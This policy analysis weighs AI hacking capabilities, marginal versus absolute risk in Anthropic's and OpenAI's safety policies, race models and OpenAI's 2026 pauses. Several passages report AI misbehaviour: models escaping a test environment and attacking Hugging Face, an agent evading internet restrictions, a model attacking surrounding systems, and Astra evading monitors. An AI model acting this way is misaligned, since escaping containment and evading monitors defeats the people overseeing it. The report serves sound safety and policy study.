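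VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 of the year's recorded flaws and knows of attacks on only two of them. If these flaws had been attacked at the same rate as recorded flaws in general, the expected number would be about six, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in twenty. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that the programme worked, since Anthropic withholds details of a flaw while maintainers repair it. Many of these flaws are also recent, so attackers have had less time to use them.

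Fixing so many flaws so quickly creates its own problems, because every patch changes software that people rely on. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any previous full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Its customers had to choose between testing the changes properly and installing them quickly.

In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, but the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching flaws that AI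 had found. That explanation covers only the NSA's outage, but it may lead careful organisations to install patches more slowly, which would lengthen the time defenders need.

### When did an unguarded model catch up?

A few outsiders got access to Mythos Preview almost immediately, through the contractors' breach in April. For everyone else, the diffusion lag ended when someone published a comparable model that anyone could run without Anthropic's filters.

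UK AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not caught up by July. In the autumn, one blogger described Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as equal to Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI's index neither confirms nor refutes. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in October, but its lag of six to seven months puts it level with the best models of March or April, around when Mythos Preview was announced. Mythos Preview was such a large jump that a model matching the best of March could be far weaker than one matching the best of mid-April.

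Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the clearest match. Moonshot released it in October and published the weights in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which AISI published on December 8, compared the two models on three new simulated networks. AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level.

One of the simulations is a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software and other standard protections. Kimi K3.1 Pro took it over completely in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. Neither model completed the hardest network simulation, so both may still be unable to take over better-protected targets.

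AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing as released, and that each successful attack cost about $42. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Moonshot had tried to limit the danger by removing hacking data before releasing the weights, but the test suggests that this was not enough.

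AISI compared the model with Mythos 5, on tests that didn't exist in April, so the result is indirect evidence about Mythos Preview. But according to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so a model that equals Mythos 5 has probably caught up with Mythos Preview too.

About seven to eight months passed between the announcement on April 7 and the release of the open weights in November. The lag is roughly a month longer if counted from when partners first used Mythos Preview, and closer to six months if the blogger is right about GLM-5.3. A range of six to nine months covers these possibilities and includes the nine months in the hospital example. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. The first open-weight one arrived five or six months after that forecast.

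### Was the lag long enough for repairs?

The delay was long enough for a company that had the model in April and repaired its own products. Suppose maintainers patch a flaw in two weeks and users take nine weeks to install the patch, as Landolt and colleagues assumed in their simulation. The whole repair then takes 11 weeks, so a flaw reported in May is closed by August, three months before Moonshot published its weights.

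A flaw had to be reported by about mid-August for its repair to be complete by November 1. Most of the open-source reports probably came later. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic's ledger had 2,736 entries on September 8 and 7,349 on November 2, so 63% appeared in the last eight weeks. Some may have reached maintainers before Anthropic listed them, and many are duplicates. Even so, thousands of reported flaws had no patch when the new model's weights came out, so the exposure window had opened for software with those flaws.

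SecurityPal (2026), a security company, goes further and argues that Glasswing itself creates exposure, because a flaw is most dangerous between its discovery and its repair. But the flaws existed before Anthropic looked, and for undisclosed ones Anthropic publishes only a coded fingerprint that reveals nothing useful. The danger grows when someone else finds the same flaw, and VulnCheck thinks that is already happening. Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. VulnCheck attributes the rise to others finding and fixing the flaws first, which suggests that attackers could find them too.

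SecurityPal's account of who benefited is better supported. Large companies repaired their own code quickly while volunteers fell behind. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, describes Glasswing as early access for a few major technology companies. After the June expansion about 200 organisations had access, which is at best about one in a thousand of the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic itself thinks will need the most advanced tools.

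Anthropic chose these partners for their reach. It estimates that, for most of the newer partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so a repair at one partner can protect many customers who never had the model. That is a good reason to start with those firms. Finding flaws is less helpful to an open-source project with two volunteers, because a list of flaws gives them more work unless somebody also pays for the repairs. Anthropic seems to have accepted this, since it said in June that it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

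It is harder to say how much of the benefit came from withholding Mythos Preview. In three weeks this spring, companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code, so Glasswing's publicity and money might have achieved a good deal with public models alone. The strongest reason for the delay is still that Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at building attacks, and open-weight models took at least six months to follow.

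Three kinds of data would help settle how much the delay achieved:

- **Repair dates from the partners.** If users had installed fixes for most of the 10,000 serious flaws before November, the delay bought useful time. If the partners' own backlogs look like the open-source one, it mostly produced longer lists.
- **Break-ins after November.** Investigators could compare similar organisations that joined in April, joined in June or never joined. If customers of the partners fare as well as the partners themselves, the benefits spread beyond the selected firms.
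- **A rerun of the search.** Testers could give Kimi K3.1 Pro the open-source code as it stood in April and count how many of Anthropic's flaws it finds. The more of the unpatched ones it finds, the more dangerous the backlog is. Running an older public model on the same budget would show how much of the finding needed Mythos Preview at all.

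## Should a developer's risk be judged alone or against its rivals'?

Since November, anyone has been able to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, a powerful hacking model, without filters. The leading American companies still filter theirs, and OpenAI admits that its extra checks sometimes block legitimate security work. Such a company could conclude that its filters now achieve less, because a criminal can use the free model. It could also conclude that it should be more careful with whatever it builds next, because that will probably end up without filters too.

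Both arguments start from the fact that some developers protect their models badly. A company that considers marginal risk would take the free model into account when setting its filters, and one that considers only absolute risk would not. Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules that let them consider marginal risk under certain conditions.

### How five small risks can double the total

Suppose the world faces a 1.0% chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and five developers each release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points. Together they double the risk to 2.0%, but each developer can point out that it causes only a tenth of that. A rule that let each developer add up to 0.3 points would allow all five releases.

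Here each developer's share of the risk is separate, so if one withdraws, the total falls from 2% to 1.8%. Marginal risk is a good measure of what each developer adds, but judging whether 0.2 points is small requires knowing how many others add the same amount.

Now suppose that all five models offer the same dangerous ability, and that one release is enough to make it available to everyone. The risk is 2.0% if any of the five developers releases its model and 1.0% if none does. If only one holds back, the risk stays at 2.0%, so each can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though the five releases together add one percentage point. An agreement among all five to hold back would halve the risk.

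Most real cases fall between these two. The effect of withdrawing depends on how much of a developer's business its rivals would take over, and how dangerously they would handle it. Suppose a careful developer adds 0.1 points of risk, while a careless rival doing all the same business would add 0.3. Withdrawal then lowers total risk only if the rival takes over less than a third of the business. If the rival takes over half, withdrawal removes 0.1 points and adds 0.15, but if it takes over a fifth, withdrawal adds only 0.06.

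Two people can agree about how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whether to release it, because they expect the developer's rivals to do different things. Judging a developer's risk alone gives the same answer as assuming that nobody would take its place.

The answer also depends on the time period considered. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, nobody published a comparable open-weight model for roughly six to nine months. If Anthropic had released the model without filters in April, the release would have added most of the model's absolute risk during those months, because attackers had no equally good substitute. The argument that others will build it anyway can hold over two years but fail over six months, which is longer than Mozilla needed to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox.

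### What both measures leave out

The example treats customers and attackers alike, but they choose models differently. A careful developer that stays in business may win ordinary customers from a careless one, but it won't win many attackers, who will use the unguarded model either way. To reduce the risk of misuse, it has to use its position in other ways, such as developing safeguards that others adopt or persuading governments to act. Those benefits may be real, but they are much harder to measure than market share.

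A leading developer is also partly responsible for its rivals' models, as Anthropic acknowledges. Yet Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If a rival distilled its model from Claude, Anthropic could have prevented some of the risk that model poses, so it shouldn't count all of that risk as unavoidable.

Absolute risk doesn't solve this problem, because it includes only the risk from a developer's own systems. When the smaller company released its partial copy of Alder's model, neither measure counted Alder's role in creating that copy as part of Alder's risk.

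Counting such copies would give a developer reason to take more care. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI predicts that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay within a few American companies for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. A developer that believes this could treat creating a dangerous ability as risky in itself, even if its own filters are excellent. With automated AI R&D, it would have to consider where its discoveries will spread as well as who can use its research agents.

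Neither company has made this a general rule, although Anthropic's recommendations for securing model weights get stricter if dangerous attackers remain outside a safety agreement. Otherwise, neither policy requires stronger safeguards when rivals are badly prepared, but both allow weaker ones.

### Why did Anthropic change its promise?

Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. In the introduction to its policy, it adds that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. In terms of the example, Anthropic expects rivals to take over much of its role and handle it worse. It presents this as something to prepare for that "has not yet arisen".

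According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI similarly argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to rivals, and says its own recent pause in training and evaluation set it back against competitors.

Anthropic also gave more practical reasons in its February announcement. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. In biology, its models began to pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because stronger models had appeared by the time it ended. Meanwhile, American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

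This ambiguity is a good reason not to tie a pause to a sharp threshold. It is a weaker reason to judge developers by marginal risk, since a company that can't tell how dangerous its own model is will find it even harder to assess a rival's.

Anthropic's remaining reason was that one company might be unable to build the required safeguards alone. Its example was RAND's fifth and highest security level, which RAND called "currently not possible" and thought would probably require help from national security agencies. But at the acceleration threshold, Anthropic now recommends only about level four to the industry. Level four is still extremely demanding, since it means stopping states from stealing model weights, but the example doesn't show that a company couldn't reach it alone.

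### Was the rewrite an improvement?

GovAI's initial concern is that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have embarrassed the company and might have led regulators to step in. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously. GovAI doubts that anyone will react as strongly if Anthropic reports that the risk is unacceptable and justifies going ahead anyway.

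Anthropic's experience with biology partly answers this question. If the company paused work but couldn't show that its models were dangerous, competitors and officials might see the pause as an overreaction or an opportunity. A pause is most persuasive when the evidence is already strong, and Anthropic expects to spend a long time without such evidence.

GovAI worries less about the lost promise than some critics do, partly because it never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The promise also had an exception in a footnote. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The exception became much broader in 2024, when Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to,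 without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would also put serious effort into urging the American government to act.

Many readers nevertheless took the promise to be unconditional. GovAI reports that some lost trust in Anthropic, which had failed to correct that impression. Anthropic can fairly answer that it has now made the exception visible, but those critics still have less reason to rely on its future promises.

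The best argument for the rewrite is that Anthropic can be more candid about risk when declaring that a model has crossed a threshold has smaller consequences. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have to build very costly safeguards or stop. GovAI notes that this gave the company a reason not to declare it. That incentive could have been very strong in August, when Anthropic estimated that its speedup was just below its acceleration threshold.

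GovAI compares three courses that Anthropic could have taken. It could have paused as promised and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The third course, which Anthropic took and GovAI prefers, was to drop the promise and explain why. Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead, so it still has an incentive to understate that risk, but a weaker one.

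The change in the default may matter more than any of this. GovAI explains that the old policy began with strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors were careless. The new one begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic knows almost nothing about a rival's protections, it has no grounds for departing from the default under either policy, so the strong safeguards would stay under the old one and the weaker safeguards under the new one. Evidence about rivals is usually scarce, so the default will often determine which safeguards apply.

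GovAI also fears that other companies will cite the rewrite when they weaken their own promises, without copying the risk reports and public goals that came with it. It argues that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had by then.

### When would Anthropic still delay?

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic makes promises that depend on its competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for those that cross its acceleration threshold. The last row of the table shows the case the appendix doesn't cover.

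| What Anthropic knows about rivals | What it promises | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it has matched them |
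| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor is close and careless, or Anthropic can't tell | Nothing specific to competitors | It would "strongly consider" a pause |

These promises fit the calculation in the earlier example. When Anthropic is far ahead, nobody can quickly take its place, so stopping removes nearly all the risk it adds. When every rival is careful, going ahead with weaker protections than theirs does not improve safety. The argument for continuing is strongest when a careless rival is close behind, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case.

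The second promise is hard to trigger because doubt about a single rival is enough to cancel it. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant rivals and is 80% sure that each is well protected. If those judgments are independent, it can be only 41% sure that all four are. Even at 95% for each, it would be only 81% sure about all four. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

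The promise about a lead has a different weakness. It lasts only as long as the lead does, so the duty to delay can end before Anthropic has contained the risk if rivals start to catch up. The policy also leaves "soon" and "significant lead" undefined. Anthropic has told investors that it may imminently meet its acceleration threshold, which appears to satisfy half of the condition. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, but OpenAI has already announced an automated research intern, so the uncovered case is probably the closest to the present situation.

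Anthropic added in April that it may consider a pause even where the appendix doesn't require one. But outsiders can't rely on this as they could on a duty to pause.

### What happens when Anthropic relies on marginal risk?

Anthropic still has to assess absolute risk in every risk report, after allowing for its safeguards. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk competitors already pose. This partly addresses the five-developer problem. If each developer published only the comparison with its rivals, nobody could see the total risk. Comparable figures for absolute risk from all five would at least let a government see that each small share was part of a large total.

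Extra requirements apply if Anthropic decides that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by its small share. It must then cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, now and in the future
- how far that comparison affected its decision
- what benefits, if any, would come from keeping its models or advancing further
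- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The last requirement partly addresses GovAI's complaint about regulation, because a company that blames a collective action problem has to show what it did about it. But the list covers only Anthropic, its competitors and its advocacy, so the company doesn't have to estimate how long hospitals, software maintainers or health agencies would need to prepare. It could conclude that its release adds little to an already high risk without finding out whether a few months' delay would let defenders finish preparing.

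Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints board members. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both give explicit approval. If it plays a smaller role, Anthropic has to write the extra analysis but doesn't need their approval. The policy doesn't specify who judges how large the role was.

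Also requiring approval from the board and the Trust makes it harder for a few executives to talk themselves into a risky release, but it doesn't give either body better information about competitors. They would be judging a comparison that Anthropic's own staff had prepared, often from public evidence. GovAI suggests going further and requiring the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability, whatever the justification. That would remove the need to decide whether marginal risk had played a major role.

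### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI added its own rule in April 2025. It applies when another leading developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in any of the three areas that OpenAI's framework covers, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that capability, but only if:

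- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's own wording is narrower in that it allows the company to adjust its safeguards but not abandon them. It is also broader, because it covers a rival that has developed such a system without releasing it.

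OpenAI wrote the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but it would only stop companies from letting their safeguards fall below a careless rival's. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 out of 100 and the rival's score 30. Neither OpenAI nor any other company that adopts the same rule may drop below 30, but they could all gradually lower their scores towards 31 without breaking the third condition.

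Whether they did would depend on the first condition, which has the same weakness as the five-developer example. Each company might judge that its own adjustment made no meaningful difference, even though several such adjustments could add up to a large one. The condition would be much stronger if OpenAI had to assume that every other company would make the same adjustment.

OpenAI can also consider rivals without using this clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One factor the group weighs is the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it estimates from other companies' models and any public evidence about their safeguards. None of the three conditions applies to that step. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, so a careful reader might notice a rival's influence, but the company may summarise or redact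 the details.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 text, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If the standard is vague, outsiders may be unable to tell whether OpenAI has lowered it or has decided that its safeguards now meet it.

### Has either company used its rule?

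The public evidence suggests neither has. Anthropic's changelog, which runs to July 2026, records no change to the marginal-risk procedure since February. The procedure applies only when Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high, and both of its 2026 risk reports rated the risk from automated R&D as low or very low. Those ratings cover only Anthropic's own models, so they aren't conclusive, but a company that thinks its own risk is low has little need to argue that its rivals pose more.

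The absolute rating therefore matters a great deal, because a high risk that Anthropic mistakenly rated as low would not trigger the extra analysis or the votes of the board and the Trust.

OpenAI's clause was still in place in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August the company was rewriting the document because its models were reaching the framework's critical levels. No finished replacement seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether the clause will survive.

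The release of Astra would have been an obvious time to use it, since Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. Instead, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding computer systems to get out of a hard task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

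OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on September 3, likewise compares Astra with its predecessor, not with competitors. It reports as a setback that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI still concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. Critics may disagree, but OpenAI didn't defend that conclusion by pointing to a less careful rival.

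Kimi K3.1 Pro may be the first real test of the clause. OpenAI rates a model High in hacking if, among other things, it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Given AISI's test results, OpenAI could plausibly argue that a rival has released a High model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would still have to show that weaker filters on its own models wouldn't meaningfully add to the risk. That would be difficult if the weaker filters enabled attackers who can use a simple website but can't run a large model themselves.

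### Who can check a rival's safeguards?

Outsiders can check an open-weight model fairly well. AISI and CAISI can download it, count how many dangerous requests it refuses and measure what it can do. They don't need to assess how well the developer guards the weights, because the weights are already public.

Developers know much less about a rival's closed model, and the most important facts about automated AI R&D concern models that companies use internally. They can see the closed model's public test scores and try to get past its filters, but they can't see whether the rival monitors its research agents, how it stores its weights or what its unreleased models can do. Even METR, with private access to Anthropic, found parts of the company's case for its own models unconvincing. A case by Anthropic about OpenAI, or the reverse, would normally rest on far less evidence.

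A company that judges its rivals also has an interest in finding them careless, because it can then release sooner or spend less on safeguards, even if the judgment is wrong. Wrongly finding them careful may delay it by months. Rivals, in turn, have an incentive to publish their strengths and hide their weaknesses. Neither company's rule requires an independent body to confirm the comparison before the company acts, although OpenAI would have to share supporting information.

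Outside evaluators are starting to get the access they need to compare one developer's risk with another's. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. METR has also worked with Anthropic's internal data, so it will have looked inside both companies.

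An evaluator that reviews two companies may not be allowed to tell either what it learned about the other. Anthropic forbids its external reviewers to disclose confidential information, which is reasonable, since details of a company's security could help thieves. The evaluator could avoid the problem by publishing a limited finding, such as whether each company's monitoring covers all of its research agents, but the companies would have to agree on what to measure. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting to make collective action easier.

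Shared evaluators would still cover only the companies that let them in, and the competitor a developer cites to justify going ahead is usually not one of them. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee every relevant leading developer and decide whether each one's safety arguments are good enough.

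## Should a well-prepared developer slow down if the world is not ready?

No third party oversees every leading developer yet, so each company decides for itself whether to slow down. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company from the hospital example, has excellent safeguards but knows that hospitals aren't ready for its next model's hacking ability. Whether Alder should slow its research depends mainly on how far ahead it is, how much its rivals' progress depends on its own, and whether anyone will use the extra time to prepare.

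### What would one developer's slowdown achieve?

The case for slowing down starts from the leader's influence on other developers. If the leader reaches a dangerous ability later, rivals that copy or build on its work should reach it later too, which gives defenders more time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in July that developers may have to pace AI "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden".

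The hospital example shows when this works. Without a slowdown, Alder has the ability at month 0, it spreads at month 9, and defenders need 12 months. Now suppose Alder delays its research by six months:

| Who slows down | Ability spreads (month) | Exposure window if defenders start at month 0 | Exposure window if they start when Alder has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 3 months | 3 months |
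| Alder, and its rivals don't depend on it | 9 | 3 months | 9 months |
| Alder, and half its delay passes to rivals | 12 | None | 6 months |
| Everyone, or Alder's rivals depend on it completely | 15 | None | 3 months |

If defenders wait until the ability exists, Alder's slowdown never helps, because it delays their start at least as much as it delays the threat. If rivals are independent, the slowdown triples the exposure window. Alder therefore has to tell defenders what it expects its next model to do before that model exists.

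Alder could instead build the model and hold it back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That gives defenders a warning and a tool. But Alder could still use the model to speed up its own research, so the next dangerous ability would arrive just as soon. Slowing the research itself is the better response when defenders are already falling behind on several threats.

Rivals probably differ a lot in how much they depend on the leader. A developer that trains on Claude's outputs would soon run short of better outputs to train on if Anthropic stopped improving Claude. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have large research programmes of their own and would lose much less.

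Another argument for slowing down is that some mistakes are permanent. If Alder waits and hospitals turn out to be ready, it loses only six months, but if it goes ahead and they aren't, nobody can recall the free copies of the model. This is a good reason to wait when the evidence is unclear, though a lost lead may be permanent too. In its June report on AI building AI, Anthropic warned that a developer that continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". Automation increases this risk, because a rival whose agents have doubled its pace makes a normal year's progress during a six-month pause.

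### What would it cost?

The main objection to slowing down is that a less careful company would take the lead, but a developer that pauses for less time than its lead would still be ahead afterward. Mythos Preview was a few months ahead of its nearest rival in hacking, so Anthropic could probably have kept its lead in that skill through a pause of several weeks, but not through a pause of a year.

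It also matters who would overtake the developer that pauses. Developers that publish powerful models without effective filters are usually further behind, so if Anthropic stopped for three months, the new leader would more likely be OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which also guard their models. The objection is much stronger against a pause of a year or more, which would give the least careful developers time to catch up too.

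Another objection is that some safety problems may appear only in the most capable models, which a company that falls behind can't study. But a company that pauses can still study the models it already has, and can move staff and computing power to that work from building new models. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems in August, it moved safety and alignment work first. The loss to safety research becomes serious only if the pause lasts so long that other companies' models behave in ways the paused company's models do not.

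A slowdown would also delay benefits, such as the economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases that IFP mentions. The harm to patients from a six-month delay in AI drug discovery depends on what is holding treatments up. If promising drugs are already waiting for clinical trials, the delay might do almost no harm. If trial centres have room, patients could wait six months longer for a cure, and some would die in that time.

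A company that slows its research can keep selling its existing models. Anthropic expects major economic changes even if AI never gets any better, because most organisations have barely begun to use existing AI. A slowdown therefore loses the benefits that need a more capable model, and the longer it lasts, the greater the loss.

### When can a leader afford to be careful?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to work out how cautious a leader can be and still win. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

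Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as:

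s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or more simply, s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, capped at 1, so it can be fully careful only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level can be no higher than 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.2, the same lead is enough for complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. But sharing discoveries could backfire, because it may reduce the lead as well as the enmity.

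In most versions of the model, the race becomes more dangerous when there are more competitors or when teams know more about each other's capabilities. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability have a 50% chance of disaster. If they know everyone's capability, the chance is 67%, because a close runner-up learns that cutting corners on safety could win the race. With five teams, the chances are 80% and 83%. This result counts against having developers publish how fast they are progressing. But the teams in the model never negotiate, and a main reason to publish that information is to check whether an agreement to slow down is working.

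The model also leaves out copying, which lets a leader be more careful than it could be if its rivals worked independently. Suppose each point of capability that the leader gives up for safety also lowers the runner-up's capability by a quarter of a point. The runner-up must then cut safety further to overtake, and the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/(e − 0.25). In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that doubles the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8.

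Nobody outside the teams appears in the model. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions, so it is zero for a leader with complete safety, even if hospitals are unprepared. Waiting for hospitals to prepare would use up the lead just as precautions do, and a company that needs its whole lead to make its own AI safe has no time left to wait for others. We can't use the model to calculate how much of its lead a real company could spare, because it measures the lead in units of safety instead of months, and enmity is hard to measure at all.

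### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its work several times between July and October. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describe the earlier pauses. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) covers the trigger and scope of the last one.

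| When | What prompted it | What OpenAI stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face | Using leading models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then cleared other work case by case |
| August 7 | It couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability | Internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | Until each activity met the rules; much of it was still paused on August 18 |
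| Announced August 18 | The July attack, the Astra results and rapid internal progress | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold afterwards |
| September 20 to October 1 | An agent in training got around internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |

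Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that the Astra decision might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it added as a safeguard used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

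Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. By November, OpenAI had concluded that isolated computers alone could not contain its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access.

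All four pauses responded to gaps in OpenAI's own readiness. Neither OpenAI's announcements nor the press reports cite the world's unreadiness for faster AI research as a reason. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closest when, as Axios reported in August, he told reporters of an urgent need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". But OpenAI didn't make the restart depend on anyone else's preparations. Anthropic did hold back Mythos Preview because the world was unprepared, but it delayed the model's release, not its own research.

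A company that pauses to repair its own monitoring is in charge of the repairs and can tell when they are finished. If it instead paused until hospitals were ready, it would have to rely on thousands of other organisations, and it couldn't tell its staff or investors when work would resume.

The two training pauses with known lengths, in August and September, lasted 25 days in total. If every developer had matched them, and this had delayed the spread of the hacking ability by the full 25 days, a three-month exposure window would have shrunk by less than a month. Pauses of this length give a developer time to fix a faulty test environment, but they give the makers of hospital software little extra time.

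Other developers didn't match OpenAI's pauses. A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI later wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The competitive harm is hard to judge from outside, but a short pause doesn't keep a company from competing. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 16 days after announcing its two-week pause in August.

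Axios also quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as saying that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a delay of fixed length. On that view, OpenAI's pauses are a useful precedent. The standards could also cover outside readiness, for example by including the share of hospitals that had installed a critical repair. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, expects the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure as well as on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned.

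### Why reject slowing alone but support slowing together?

In its June report, Anthropic says that slowing AI development would "likely" be a good thing if the world could do it effectively, because societies and safety researchers would have more time to keep up. But it expects a pause by one developer to achieve much less, since that would change which developer leads without starting the wider discussion that Anthropic thinks is missing.

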